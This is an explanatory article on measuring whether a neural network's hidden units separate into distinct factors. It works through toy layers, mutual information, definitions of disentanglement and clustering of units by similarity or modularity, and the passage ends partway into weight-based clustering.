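# Measuring whether the hidden units of a neural network separate into distinct factors

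## What it means for hidden units to separate into factors

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer between the input and the output holds a list of numbers. Each position in that list is a hidden unit, and the number there for a particular input is the unit's activation. A layer with 500 hidden units therefore describes every picture by 500 activations. Nobody decides in advance what each hidden unit responds to. That results from training, which adjusts the network until its outputs are good.

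A factor is a property of the input that can vary separately from other properties, such as shape or colour. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, give the example of animals, whose factors might include their size, the length of their ears, and whether they have feet or fins. A layer is usually called "disentangled" if its units divide along its factors, for example if some units respond to shape whatever the colour and the rest respond to colour whatever the shape. In other layers, every unit might respond to a blend of factors. To find out whether a layer is disentangled, an investigator proposes candidate groups, which are sets of hidden units that might each carry one factor. Groups that cover all the units without overlapping form a partition, and a partition into two groups is a bipartition.

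If a layer's hidden units separate into factors, someone trying to explain the network can study one group of units at a time, and an engineer can edit one property without changing the others. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) describes the key promise of disentanglement as parts that people can analyse or control independently. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, add that it can help with fairness, since a lender or employer could remove the part of a representation that carries gender or race.

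People also hope that separating factors will help networks generalise to new combinations. A network trained on red squares and blue circles might cope with a blue square if it keeps colour and shape apart. The evidence for this is poor. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred spot at a given position. They fed in the horizontal and vertical coordinates through separate units, so the two were perfectly separated at the input. The training data included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate but left out a block of combinations. The networks failed on those combinations, typically drawing several spots by overlaying training images, because the later layers had mixed the coordinates again. Changing the architecture or the training data so that the networks rendered each coordinate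 separately in the picture fixed the problem. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and could not confirm that disentanglement reduces the number of examples a later task needs.

Networks can learn such divisions without being designed to. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) report in *Transformers learn factored representations* that small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave each hidden factor of synthetic data its own subspace. A subspace is a set of directions in activation space, which need not line up with single units.

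### Two example layers

Suppose every input has just two factors, a shape $s$ (0 for a square, 1 for a circle) and a colour $c$ (0 for red, 1 for blue). A separate toss of a fair coin sets each factor, so the four combinations are equally common.

The duplicate layer has four hidden units. Units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy the shape, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ both copy the colour. The XOR layer has three: $h_1$ copies the shape, $h_2$ copies the colour, and $h_3$ is 1 when $s$ and $c$ differ and 0 when they agree. (Programmers call that operation "exclusive or", or XOR.)

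| Input ($s$, $c$) | Duplicate layer ($h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$, $h_4$) | XOR layer ($h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

No real layer is this clean, but with toy examples we can work out the correct answer by hand and then check whether a measure recovers it.

### Entropy and mutual information

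Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable before anyone looks at it, in bits. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322$, or about 0.47 bits, which is lower because a guess of "heads" is usually right. The same formula applies to several variables together, with one term for each combination of values. The pair $(s, c)$ has four equally likely combinations, so its joint entropy is 2 bits.

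Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

In the duplicate layer, $h_1$ and the shape $s$ each have 1 bit of entropy. Since $h_1$ always equals $s$, their joint entropy is also 1 bit, so their mutual information is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. The mutual information between $h_1$ and the colour is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, meaning that knowing the value of one doesn't change any of the probabilities for the other. An ordinary correlation coefficient can be zero even when the variables are dependent, if their relation is curved or otherwise irregular. The formula also works for groups of units if we treat the combination of activations in each group as a single variable.

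### Matching a factor and being independent

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, describe the goal of disentanglement as independent subspaces that preferably match the true factors. Independence and matching are separate goals, and either can be met without the other. A group of units matches a factor when it corresponds to a property that somebody can name, so checking for a match requires labels for that property. Independence between groups can be checked from the activations alone, whatever the groups represent.

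In ordinary data, we should expect groups of units to match factors without being independent of each other, because the factors themselves are correlated. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit, with one group of units that encodes shape perfectly and another that encodes colour perfectly. Anyone who reads "banana" off the shape units can already guess "yellow", so the two groups share information. The duplicate layer shows the size of this effect if its units stay the same but the inputs change so that $s$ and $c$ agree nine times in ten, while each remains a fair bit on its own. Once the shape is known, the colour has only 0.47 bits of entropy left, the same as the lopsided coin. The mutual information between the shape units and the colour units therefore rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, although every unit still copies what it did before.

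Forcing the groups to be independent in such a case makes them recover the factors less accurately. Funke and colleagues tried to recover two factors, with a correlation of 0.8, from noisy observations. Ordinary regression explained 91.9% of the variance in the factors, but only 87.6% once the correlation was removed from the data, because the fit had used the correlation to compensate for the noise. When they required the two recovered variables to be independent, the figures fell to 69.8% and 65.0%. A weaker requirement, conditional independence, gave 90.9% in both settings. It requires that, among inputs with the same value of one factor, the two recovered variables carry no information about each other. The altered duplicate layer also meets this requirement, since among circles alone the shape units never vary and so carry no information about the other group.

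Hidden units can be independent of each other without each matching a single factor. Suppose size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve. Their sum and difference are then also independent and follow matching bell curves. A layer with one unit for the sum and one for the difference would pass any test of independence, yet each unit mixes size with brightness. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution can be scrambled in infinitely many ways into new variables with exactly the same distribution, where every new variable depends on every old factor. The scrambled variables can generate the same observations as the originals, so a method that uses only the observations cannot tell which set is the real one without assumptions about the data or the model.

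The XOR layer contains a small example of this in the units $h_1$ and $h_3$. All four combinations of their values are equally common, so they are independent, and together they determine the input completely. But $h_3$ represents whether the input's two bits differ, which is neither shape nor colour. Statistically, "differs" is as good a property as "blue", since describing each input by its shape and whether its bits differ loses no information, and colour is privileged only because people have a use for it.

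### What a good measure ought to report

With the original independent bits, the duplicate layer should count as cleanly separated into $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$, because each group matches one factor and the groups share no information. The copying within each group should not count against the layer. The four units' separate entropies sum to 4 bits, but their joint entropy is only 2 bits. A measure of overall dependence among units, such as total correlation, includes this 2-bit difference whether the dependence is within groups or between them. A good measure should also detect a bad partition. If $h_1$ is paired with $h_3$ and $h_2$ with $h_4$, each group holds a complete copy of the input, and the groups share 2 bits.

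In the XOR layer, units $h_1$ and $h_2$ each match a factor, and a measure of matching should give them credit for it. Unit $h_3$ depends on both factors, and a good measure should flag it as mixed. A measure that considers one factor at a time will miss this, because $h_3$ has zero mutual information with shape and zero with colour, so it looks uninformative even though it has 1 bit of mutual information with the pair.

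The same problem arises with independence. Any two units in the XOR layer determine the third, but every pair is independent, so an investigator who tested only pairs would wrongly conclude that all three are unrelated. If we split off any one unit, it has 1 bit of entropy, the other two have 2 bits, and all three together have 2 bits, so the two sides share 1 bit. A good measure of independence should show that no bipartition of this layer divides it into independent groups.

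### No agreed definition

These verdicts depend on the definition of "disentangled", which researchers have not settled. Ridgeway and Mozer called the ideal "somewhat up for debate" in 2018, and Almudévar and Ortega still found no widely agreed definition in 2024. A common definition, which Almudévar and Ortega trace to Bengio and colleagues in 2013, requires that a change in one unit correspond to a change in one factor. Other researchers require the reverse, that a change in one factor alter only one unit. The duplicate layer satisfies the 2013 definition but fails the reversed one, because swapping a square for a circle changes both $h_1$ and $h_2$.

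Many authors now split the idea into separate criteria. Disentanglement in the narrow sense, which Ridgeway and Mozer call modularity, means that each unit carries information about at most one factor. Completeness, or compactness, means that only a few units, ideally one, carry information about each factor. Explicitness means that a simple procedure can recover a factor's value from the units. According to *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), perfect modularity implies perfect compactness when there are exactly as many units as factors and the units represent every factor. With more units than factors, a layer can meet one criterion without the other, as the duplicate layer does, and disentanglement metrics that reward different criteria will then give it different scores.

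Compactness is a doubtful part of the definition. Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out and give a persuasive example. An object's orientation is a single factor, but two units holding the sine and cosine of the angle represent it better than one unit holding the angle, because they give 359° and 1° similar values. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) also keeps only modularity and explicitness. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) instead bases its definition on how the transformations that can act on the world split into independent families, and it allows a factor to occupy a subspace of several dimensions. For networks that generate an output from their hidden units, *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) requires that varying one learned component change the output exactly as varying the corresponding true factors would.

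Whether the XOR layer counts as factorised depends on the definition. $h_3$ satisfies a literal reading of "informs about at most one factor", since on its own it informs about none. Almudévar and Ortega require that once a group's own factor is known, the group carry no further information about the other factors. The XOR layer fails that test whichever group includes $h_3$, because $h_3$ and the shape together determine the colour, and $h_3$ and the colour determine the shape. Liang and colleagues count a layer as factorised if some reversible transformation of its activations, even a nonlinear one, produces coordinates that each depend on one factor. Subtracting $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_1h_2$ from $h_3$ is reversible and turns $h_3$ into a constant zero. This leaves one coordinate for shape and one for colour, so the XOR layer is fully factorised by their definition.

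## Choosing the layer, the coordinates and the inputs

Before computing any score, an investigator chooses which layer to record, which coordinates to use for that layer, and which inputs to give the network. The same network can look separated or mixed depending on these choices.

### Units or directions

Suppose a layer has two units that each blend shape and colour in equal parts:

$$h_1 = \frac{s+c}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2=\frac{s-c}{\sqrt2}.$$

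The units act as axes at 45 degrees to the old ones. They preserve all the information in $s$ and $c$, since $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2 = s$ and $(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2 = c$.

If $s$ and $c$ are independent and Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) with equal variance, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent even though each mixes both factors, as in the earlier case of size and brightness. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $s$ and $c$, which is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Rotating the axes to any other angle would also give independent coordinates.

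Now let $s$ and $c$ be fair coin tosses with the values +1 and −1.

| $s$, $c$ | $h_1$, $h_2$ |
|---|---|
| +1, +1 | √2, 0 |
| +1, −1 | 0, √2 |
| −1, +1 | 0, −√2 |
| −1, −1 | −√2, 0 |

Each unit is zero half the time and takes each of its other two values a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The joint entropy is 2 bits, so the units share $1.5 + 1.5 - 2 = 1$ bit, although their covariance is still zero.

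Testing for independence can therefore reveal the mixing in the coin-toss case but not in the Gaussian one. The same limit applies to independent component analysis, which searches for the most independent directions in data. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method's algorithms provably recover linearly mixed factors only if the factors are not Gaussian. Labels reveal the mixing in both cases, because each unit has exactly half a bit of mutual information with each factor.

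Whether this layer is disentangled depends on whether its parts are taken to be groups of units or subspaces. Its units mix shape and colour, but it contains one direction for each factor, and a later layer that takes weighted sums can recover either one perfectly. Methods that group units would miss this separation, while methods that look for subspaces would find it.

### When single units line up with factors

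In a linear network, nothing favours units over other directions, because the next layer's weights can undo any rotation. But many networks pass each unit through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Whittington and colleagues proved that requiring activations to be nonnegative and pushing them to be small can make single units line up with factors.

Their theorem concerns independent factors $e_1, \dots, e_k$, each with mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. The network observes a mixture $x = De$, where the columns of $D$ are perpendicular and equally long. Its hidden activations $z$ must satisfy

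$$z = Me + b_z \ge 0, \qquad x = Wz + b_x, \qquad \lVert W\rVert_F^2 = K.$$

The activations must be a linear function of the factors, never be negative, and predict the observations exactly, and the squared read-out weights must have a fixed sum. In every layer that minimizes the average energy $\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2$ under these conditions, each unit depends on at most one factor, and the units together represent every factor.

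A mixed unit uses more energy because its factors sometimes reach their extremes together. In the rotated layer, with coin tosses of ±1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ can each fall to $-\sqrt2$, so the network must add a constant of $\sqrt2$ to each to keep it from going negative. The two constants add $2+2=4$ to the energy, and the variance of the units adds 2, for a total of 6. Units that copy $s$ and $c$ directly need constants of only 1, so their total is $1+1+2=4$.

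The condition on the read-out weights stops the network from shrinking all its activations towards zero and enlarging those weights to compensate. The theorem doesn't limit the number of units per factor. Four copies of a unit at half strength, with half-strength read-out weights, incur exactly the same penalty as the original, so a layer with duplicates can be optimal.

The theorem assumes that $z$ is linear in the factors, which is a serious restriction. The published version omitted this assumption, and Whittington and colleagues later issued a correction with a counterexample. The counterexample takes the rotated pair above, with factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, and uses separate units for the positive and negative parts of $h_1$ and $h_2$. All four units mix both factors, yet their energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear layer with the same read-out norm. Splitting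 $s$ and $c$ in the same way also gives an energy of 2/3, so the unmixed version no longer has lower energy. The evidence for alignment in layers with ReLUs is therefore experimental. In Whittington and colleagues' simulations, nonlinear networks trained with these constraints developed units that specialised in single factors.

Independence also turns out to be stronger than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived an exact condition for linear autoencoders, which are networks that encode their input and then reconstruct it. They minimised the energy of the activations plus a penalty on the weights, with activations again never negative. For two factors measured from their averages, with signs chosen so that neither minimum is further from zero than the maximum, the optimal units each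 carry one factor if and only if

$$\big(\min(w_1 s+w_2 c)\big)^2 + 2w_1w_2\langle sc\rangle > (w_1\min s)^2+(w_2\min c)^2$$

for all nonzero weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where $\langle sc\rangle$ is the average of the product. The inequality compares the energy of a mixed unit with that of two separate ones.

The inequality always holds if every combination of extreme values occurs in the data, however rarely. If our ±1 coin tosses agree nine times in ten, then $\langle sc\rangle = 0.8$, and the left side exceeds the right by $2|w_1w_2| + 1.6\,w_1w_2$, which is positive whatever the signs of the weights. The optimal units still separate shape from colour, although the two factors share 0.53 bits of information. But in one of Dorrell and colleagues' data sets, removing a single data point at a corner was enough to mix the optimal units. They found the same tendency in nonlinear networks, where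 cutting corners out of the range of the factors mixed the units more than adding correlations that left the corners in place.

An investigator can therefore consider in advance whether single units are a sensible choice, which is more likely if activations cannot be negative, training penalised large weights or activations, and the training data included the extreme combinations of factors.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

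Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if its activity depends on several task variables. The mixing in the rotated layer is linear, and a change of axes removes it. The third unit of the XOR layer has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, explain that this kind spreads activity over more dimensions, which lets linear classifiers decode that activity flexibly. There are 16 ways to label the four inputs of our example "yes" or "no". A classifier that compares a weighted sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ with a threshold can produce 14 of them, but not "the bits differ" or "the bits agree". If the sum also includes $h_3$, the classifier can produce all 16. An XOR unit may therefore be present because the task requires it.

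Units can also mix factors because of superposition, in which a network represents more factors than it has units by giving each factor a direction that is not perpendicular to the others. For example, two units can hold three factors in directions 120 degrees apart. If one factor is active with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along the other two gives −½, which a ReLU sets to zero. If two factors are active together, each reads as only ½, so the scheme works best when few factors are active at once. No rotation of this layer can give each factor its own axis, because there are three factors and only two axes. Nor can its two units be divided into three non-empty groups.

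### Testing whether units fall into categories

Mixed units might still come in distinct types, with many units sharing one mixture and many sharing another. In neuroscience, the PAIRS test checks for this by measuring whether neurons' response profiles point in more similar directions than expected by chance. Its successor, ePAIRS, accounts for some directions being more common overall. It draws its null distribution from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the data, so the null has no clusters.

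Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used a similar null on recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen. The researchers regressed the activity of each of 13,733 neurons on eight variables, such as the image's side, its contrast and the animal's choice. They dropped neurons that the regression explained poorly, then regions with fewer than 50 neurons left. Within each remaining region, they clustered the neurons by their sensitivities to the eight variables and computed the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They then repeated the procedure on Gaussian clouds with the same mean, covariance and number of points.

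Only three regions differed significantly from the null after correction for multiple tests, all primary sensory areas (one each for vision, hearing and touch). The comparison was essential because the clustering algorithm also found convincing-looking groups in the Gaussian clouds. Even in these three regions, the clusters did not correspond to single factors. In the primary visual area, they depended on a combination of whisker movement, contrast, choice and the side on which images had recently been more likely to appear. A test for categories can therefore be positive in a layer where no group matches a single factor.

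The result also depends on which units are tested. When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from all the regions that had shown no clusters, significant clusters appeared, because the regions differ from one another. Someone who pools several layers of a network could likewise rediscover the layers and mistake them for factors. Selective recording can also mislead. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that, according to one of the study's authors, earlier single-electrode studies could overlook quieter neurons that respond to many things.

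All of this evidence comes from one task. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the announcement by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute of the study's publication in *Nature* in 2026, lists the effect of other tasks as an open question. Artificial networks may also differ, but the same null is easy to apply to them.

### Inputs with correlated factors

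Correlated factors can make a correct pair of groups look dependent, as in the altered duplicate layer, or an incorrect pair look independent. Suppose $s$ and $c$ are Gaussian with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. Units that copy them share $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.8^2)$, or about 0.74 bits, of information, while the rotated units $h_1$ and $h_2$ share none, so a score based on independence would rate the mixed layer higher.

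Training can introduce the same bias. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* examines variational autoencoders, which compress each picture into a few hidden units and redraw it from them. Training also pushes the distribution of those units towards a fixed one in which they are independent. The paper proves that if the true factors are correlated, such a model can match the data perfectly only if its hidden units mix those factors.

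The experiments covered 4,260 models, of which 2,880 were trained without labels, using six methods on three families of synthetic or robot-arm images. In each data set the researchers correlated one pair of factors, sampling values $c_1$ and $c_2$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-(c_1-\alpha c_2)^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\alpha$ matches the two ranges and a smaller $\sigma$ means a tighter correlation. They measured how strongly each pair of factors was tied to the same hidden units. The table gives this entanglement score for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

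| Correlated pair | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.7$ | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

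The effect was large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets. Models trained on strongly correlated factors typically had one unit that followed the main line of the correlation and another that followed the direction across it, much like $h_1$ and $h_2$. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, showed no clear trend with the strength of the correlation. An investigator who suspects a particular pair of factors should therefore score it separately.

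A small number of labels repaired much of the mixing. On Shapes3D, a linear regression from the two mixed units to the two factors cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labels, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The units already held most of the information about the two factors, but in the wrong coordinates. Linear regression failed in some other settings, for instance when factors had no natural order, as with colour.

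These experiments changed the training data. Someone studying a finished network can still choose the inputs used for measurement, and the simplest choice is a balanced set in which every combination of factors is equally common. This removes the correlation from the score but not from the network. The balanced set may also include combinations that were absent from the training data, and the network could behave unusually on them. In one Shapes3D model examined closely in the paper, however, unseen combinations fit neatly into the existing arrangement of activations.

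If balanced inputs are unavailable, the investigator can condition on the other factors. Dorrell and colleagues measure the information between a unit and one factor among inputs that agree on all the others. This removes the 0.53 bits that $h_1$ carries about colour in the altered duplicate layer. It also detects the XOR unit, which carries 1 bit about each factor once the other is fixed. But the calculation needs enough inputs that break the correlation, and it fails completely if two factors always change together.

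### Scale, silent units and depth

The scale of a hidden unit is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation without changing the network's output. This rescaling changes distances, variances and directions, but not mutual information. If $h_1$ in the rotated layer doubles, the direction that recovered $s$ now gives $(3s+c)/2$. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation removes this arbitrariness, but it also magnifies units that barely vary and may contain little but noise.

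Some units don't vary on the chosen inputs. A silent unit like this shares no information with anything, so splitting it off from the XOR layer would produce two independent groups, even though the three working units remain inseparable. It can also make scores based on labels undefined. Whittington and colleagues divide each unit's largest mutual information with any factor by its total over all factors. For a silent unit this is zero divided by zero, so they leave inactive units out. The choice of cutoff for "inactive" can affect the result, and a unit that is silent on one set of inputs may respond to another. It helps to try several cutoffs, as Posani and colleagues did for poorly explained neurons, and to report how many units each one removes.

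The result also depends on whether the units are measured before or after the nonlinearity. With coin-toss factors, the rotated units share 1 bit of information before a ReLU but only 0.12 bits after it, because the ReLU sets their negative values to zero. The two inputs with $s=-1$ then produce the same output, so the lower dependence partly reflects lost information.

Differences between layers can be larger. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers to predict linear mixtures of independent factors. When the inputs were also linear mixtures, every layer had separate units for separate factors. When the researchers cubed the inputs, only the later layers separated the factors, probably because the early layers had to undo the cubing first. Later layers don't always separate factors better, since the networks of Liang and colleagues received separate coordinates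 and mixed them in later layers. A score from one layer is therefore weak evidence about the next, and an investigator who picks the best-scoring layer should report the other layers' scores too.

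## Sorting hidden units into candidate groups

After choosing the layer, the coordinates and the inputs, an investigator needs candidate groups of units to test. Trying every partition is infeasible, since even a layer of 64 units can be split into two groups in about $9\times10^{18}$ ways. Most methods instead compute how similar each pair of units is, which takes only 2,016 numbers for 64 units, and then group similar units together.

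### Four kinds of similarity

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compare four measures of similarity, each averaged over a set of $K$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_K$. The simplest is covariance, which is large if two units rise and fall together:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\Big\lvert\sum_{k}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\Big\rvert .$$

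Here $\bar h_i$ is the average activation of unit $i$. Because of the absolute value, a unit that copies the shape counts as similar to one that copies its opposite.

Input sensitivity is high if the same small changes to the input, such as brightening one pixel, would change both units:

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij}=\frac1K\Big\lvert\sum_k \nabla_x h_i(x_k)\cdot\nabla_x h_j(x_k)\Big\rvert .$$

The gradient $\nabla_x h_i$ gives how fast the unit changes with each number in the input. Lange and colleagues call covariance and input sensitivity "upstream" measures because they depend on how inputs affect the units.

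Their two "downstream" measures depend on what the units do to the rest of the network. Output sensitivity is high if two units push the network's outputs $y$ in the same direction or in opposite ones:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\frac1K\Big\lvert\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\Big\rvert .$$

The loss Hessian uses $L$, the error that training tries to reduce. It measures how much one unit's effect on the error depends on the activation of the other:

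$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij}=\frac1K\Big\lvert\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\Big\rvert .$$

Upstream and downstream measures can produce completely different groups. Suppose the duplicate layer feeds two outputs, $y_1=h_1+h_3$ and $y_2=h_2+h_4$. Covariance pairs $h_1$ with $h_2$ and $h_3$ with $h_4$, because those units are copies. Output sensitivity pairs $h_1$ with $h_3$ and $h_2$ with $h_4$, because those units feed the same output. With squared-error loss, the loss Hessian gives the same pairs as output sensitivity. The upstream groups are the right ones here for finding factors of the input, but the downstream groups correctly describe how the network uses the units.

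Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides $S_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$ so that the values run from 0 to 1. For covariance, this gives the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Normalising stops a few highly variable units from dominating the result.

### Graph modularity

To turn similarities into groups, Lange and colleagues borrow a score from network science called graph modularity, or $Q$. They set each unit's similarity with itself to zero and divide the remaining entries by their total, so that the whole matrix sums to 1. For a group $g$, let $e_g$ be the sum of the entries that connect two units in the group, and let $a_g$ be the sum of all entries in the rows of its units. Then

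$$Q=\sum_g\left(e_g-a_g^2\right).$$

The term $a_g^2$ is the similarity we would expect inside the group if similarity were spread at random among units, with each unit keeping its total. Without this term, the best partition would always be a single group containing every unit.

In the duplicate layer, the correlation is 1 between $h_1$ and $h_2$, 1 between $h_3$ and $h_4$, and 0 for every other pair. Each correlation appears twice in the matrix, so there are four entries of 1, which become ¼ after rescaling. For the correct partition, each group has $e_g=\tfrac12$ and $a_g=\tfrac12$, so

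$$Q=\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right)+\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right)=0.5 .$$

Putting all four units in one group gives $Q=1-1=0$. The bad partition, which pairs $h_1$ with $h_3$ and $h_2$ with $h_4$, has no similarity inside its groups, so $Q=-0.5$. The correct partition therefore has a higher $Q$ than both alternatives.

But a score of 0.5 is the most that any two groups can achieve. If a layer has $k$ groups with equal totals and no similarity between them, every $a_g$ is $1/k$, and

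$$Q=1-k\cdot\frac{1}{k^2}=1-\frac1k .$$

Three perfectly separate groups score 0.67, and ten score 0.9. If 30% of the similarity in the ten-group layer were between units in different groups, the layer would still score $0.7-0.1=0.6$, which is more than the perfectly separated duplicate layer scores. An investigator therefore can't use $Q$ to compare layers with different numbers of groups.

Unequal group sizes also distort the score. Suppose a layer has two units that copy the shape and four that copy the colour. The colour units form six pairs and the shape units only one, so the groups account for 6/7 and 1/7 of the similarity, and $Q$ falls to about 0.24 even though no similarity links the two groups. Without normalisation, the arbitrary scale of the units also affects the score. Doubling the activation of $h_1$ in the duplicate layer lowers the covariance version of $Q$ from 0.50 to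 0.44.

### Searching for the best partition

Finding the partition with the highest $Q$ exactly is too slow for large layers, so Lange and colleagues approximate it in two stages. They first subtract the expected similarity $a_ia_j$ from each entry of the rescaled matrix, where $a_i$ is the sum of row $i$. They then find the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix and split the units by the sign of their entries in that eigenvector. In the duplicate layer, it is proportional to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, so the first split separates the shape units from the colour units. The algorithm repeats this procedure on each new group and keeps a split only if it raises $Q$.

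The second stage is a Monte Carlo search. The algorithm picks a unit at random and calculates $Q$ for moving that unit to each existing group or to a new one. It usually chooses the best option but occasionally accepts a worse one, which helps it escape partitions that no single move can improve. It stores the best partition found so far. In Lange and colleagues' tests, adding this search to the eigenvector method often raised $Q$ and never lowered it. The search also worked better when it started from the eigenvector method's partition than when it started with all units in one group.

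The user doesn't have to choose the number of groups, but the partition that puts every unit in its own group can never have the highest $Q$, because it has no similarity within groups and always scores below zero.

### Structure that pairs of units cannot reveal

In the XOR layer, all three correlations are zero, so the similarity matrix contains only zeros and rescaling it would mean dividing zero by zero. Lange and colleagues' algorithm removes units that have no similarity to any other and labels them "unused", which would happen to all three units here. It would also happen to both units in a layer with one unit for shape and one for colour, even though that layer is completely separated, so clustering by correlation cannot distinguish between the two layers.

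Replacing correlation with mutual information would not help, because every pair of units in the XOR layer is independent. Input sensitivity can also fail. If the inputs are $s$ and $c$ and the network computes $h_3=s+c-2sc$, then the dot product of the gradients of $h_1$ and $h_3$ is $1-2c$, which is +1 for red inputs and −1 for blue ones. The formula sums these products over the inputs before taking the absolute value, so they cancel and the similarity is zero. Taking the absolute value for each input first would give a similarity of 1.

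Lange and colleagues acknowledge that units can be independent in pairs but dependent as a group. In preliminary work they tried comparing whole groups of units, but the measures were very sensitive to the number of units in each group, and it wasn't clear how to correct for this. They argue that pairwise similarity is still useful because clustering single dimensions is, in many cases, enough to find independent subspaces. This is reasonable for proposing groups, as long as the groups are then tested with a measure that can detect higher-order dependence.

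With a finite sample of inputs, the three correlations in the XOR layer would also differ slightly from zero by chance. The rescaling would magnify them, so the algorithm could return groups that reflect only noise.

### Dropout and the choice of similarity

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers varied three kinds of regularisation, which are techniques to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Two penalise large weights, and the third, dropout, sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. The researchers trained nine networks at each of 30 settings and discarded the 21 networks that classified fewer than 80% of the test images correctly, leaving 249. They also computed the same scores for 500 untrained networks.

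Dropout raised $Q$ far more than the weight penalties did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The researchers had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed. $Q$ rose because units within a group became near copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that had been dropped.

A higher $Q$ after dropout is therefore poor evidence that the network has separated its factors better. A layer with one unit for each factor has no $Q$, and adding a copy of each unit gives it a $Q$ of 0.5 without separating the factors any further. The algorithm rarely used more than six groups for a layer of 64 units, but it found about as many in untrained networks, so Lange and colleagues attribute the number of groups mostly to the digits themselves.

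For each layer, the researchers compared the partitions produced by all eight measures (the four above, with and without normalisation), using a score between 0 for unrelated partitions and 1 for partitions that predict each other. The input-based (upstream) measures generally agreed with one another, as did the output-based (downstream) ones, but the two families agreed little with each other. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly.

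Untrained networks already showed much of the agreement among the downstream measures, so that agreement is weak evidence of what the networks had learned. The agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training, and it was weak in networks with little regularisation. The upstream measures are therefore a better starting point for finding groups that carry factors, though covariance and input sensitivity may not give the same groups in every network.

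MNIST has no agreed list of factors, so the experiment could not show which measure is most accurate. The networks were also very small. Still, the duplicate layer shows that the two families can disagree regardless of network size, because units can share a source without sharing a destination.

### Clustering by weights

An investigator can look for groups in the network's connections instead of recording activations. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which each unit is a node and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. The graph includes the input pixels and the outputs, so a group can span several layers.

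They score a partition into $k$ groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)} .$$

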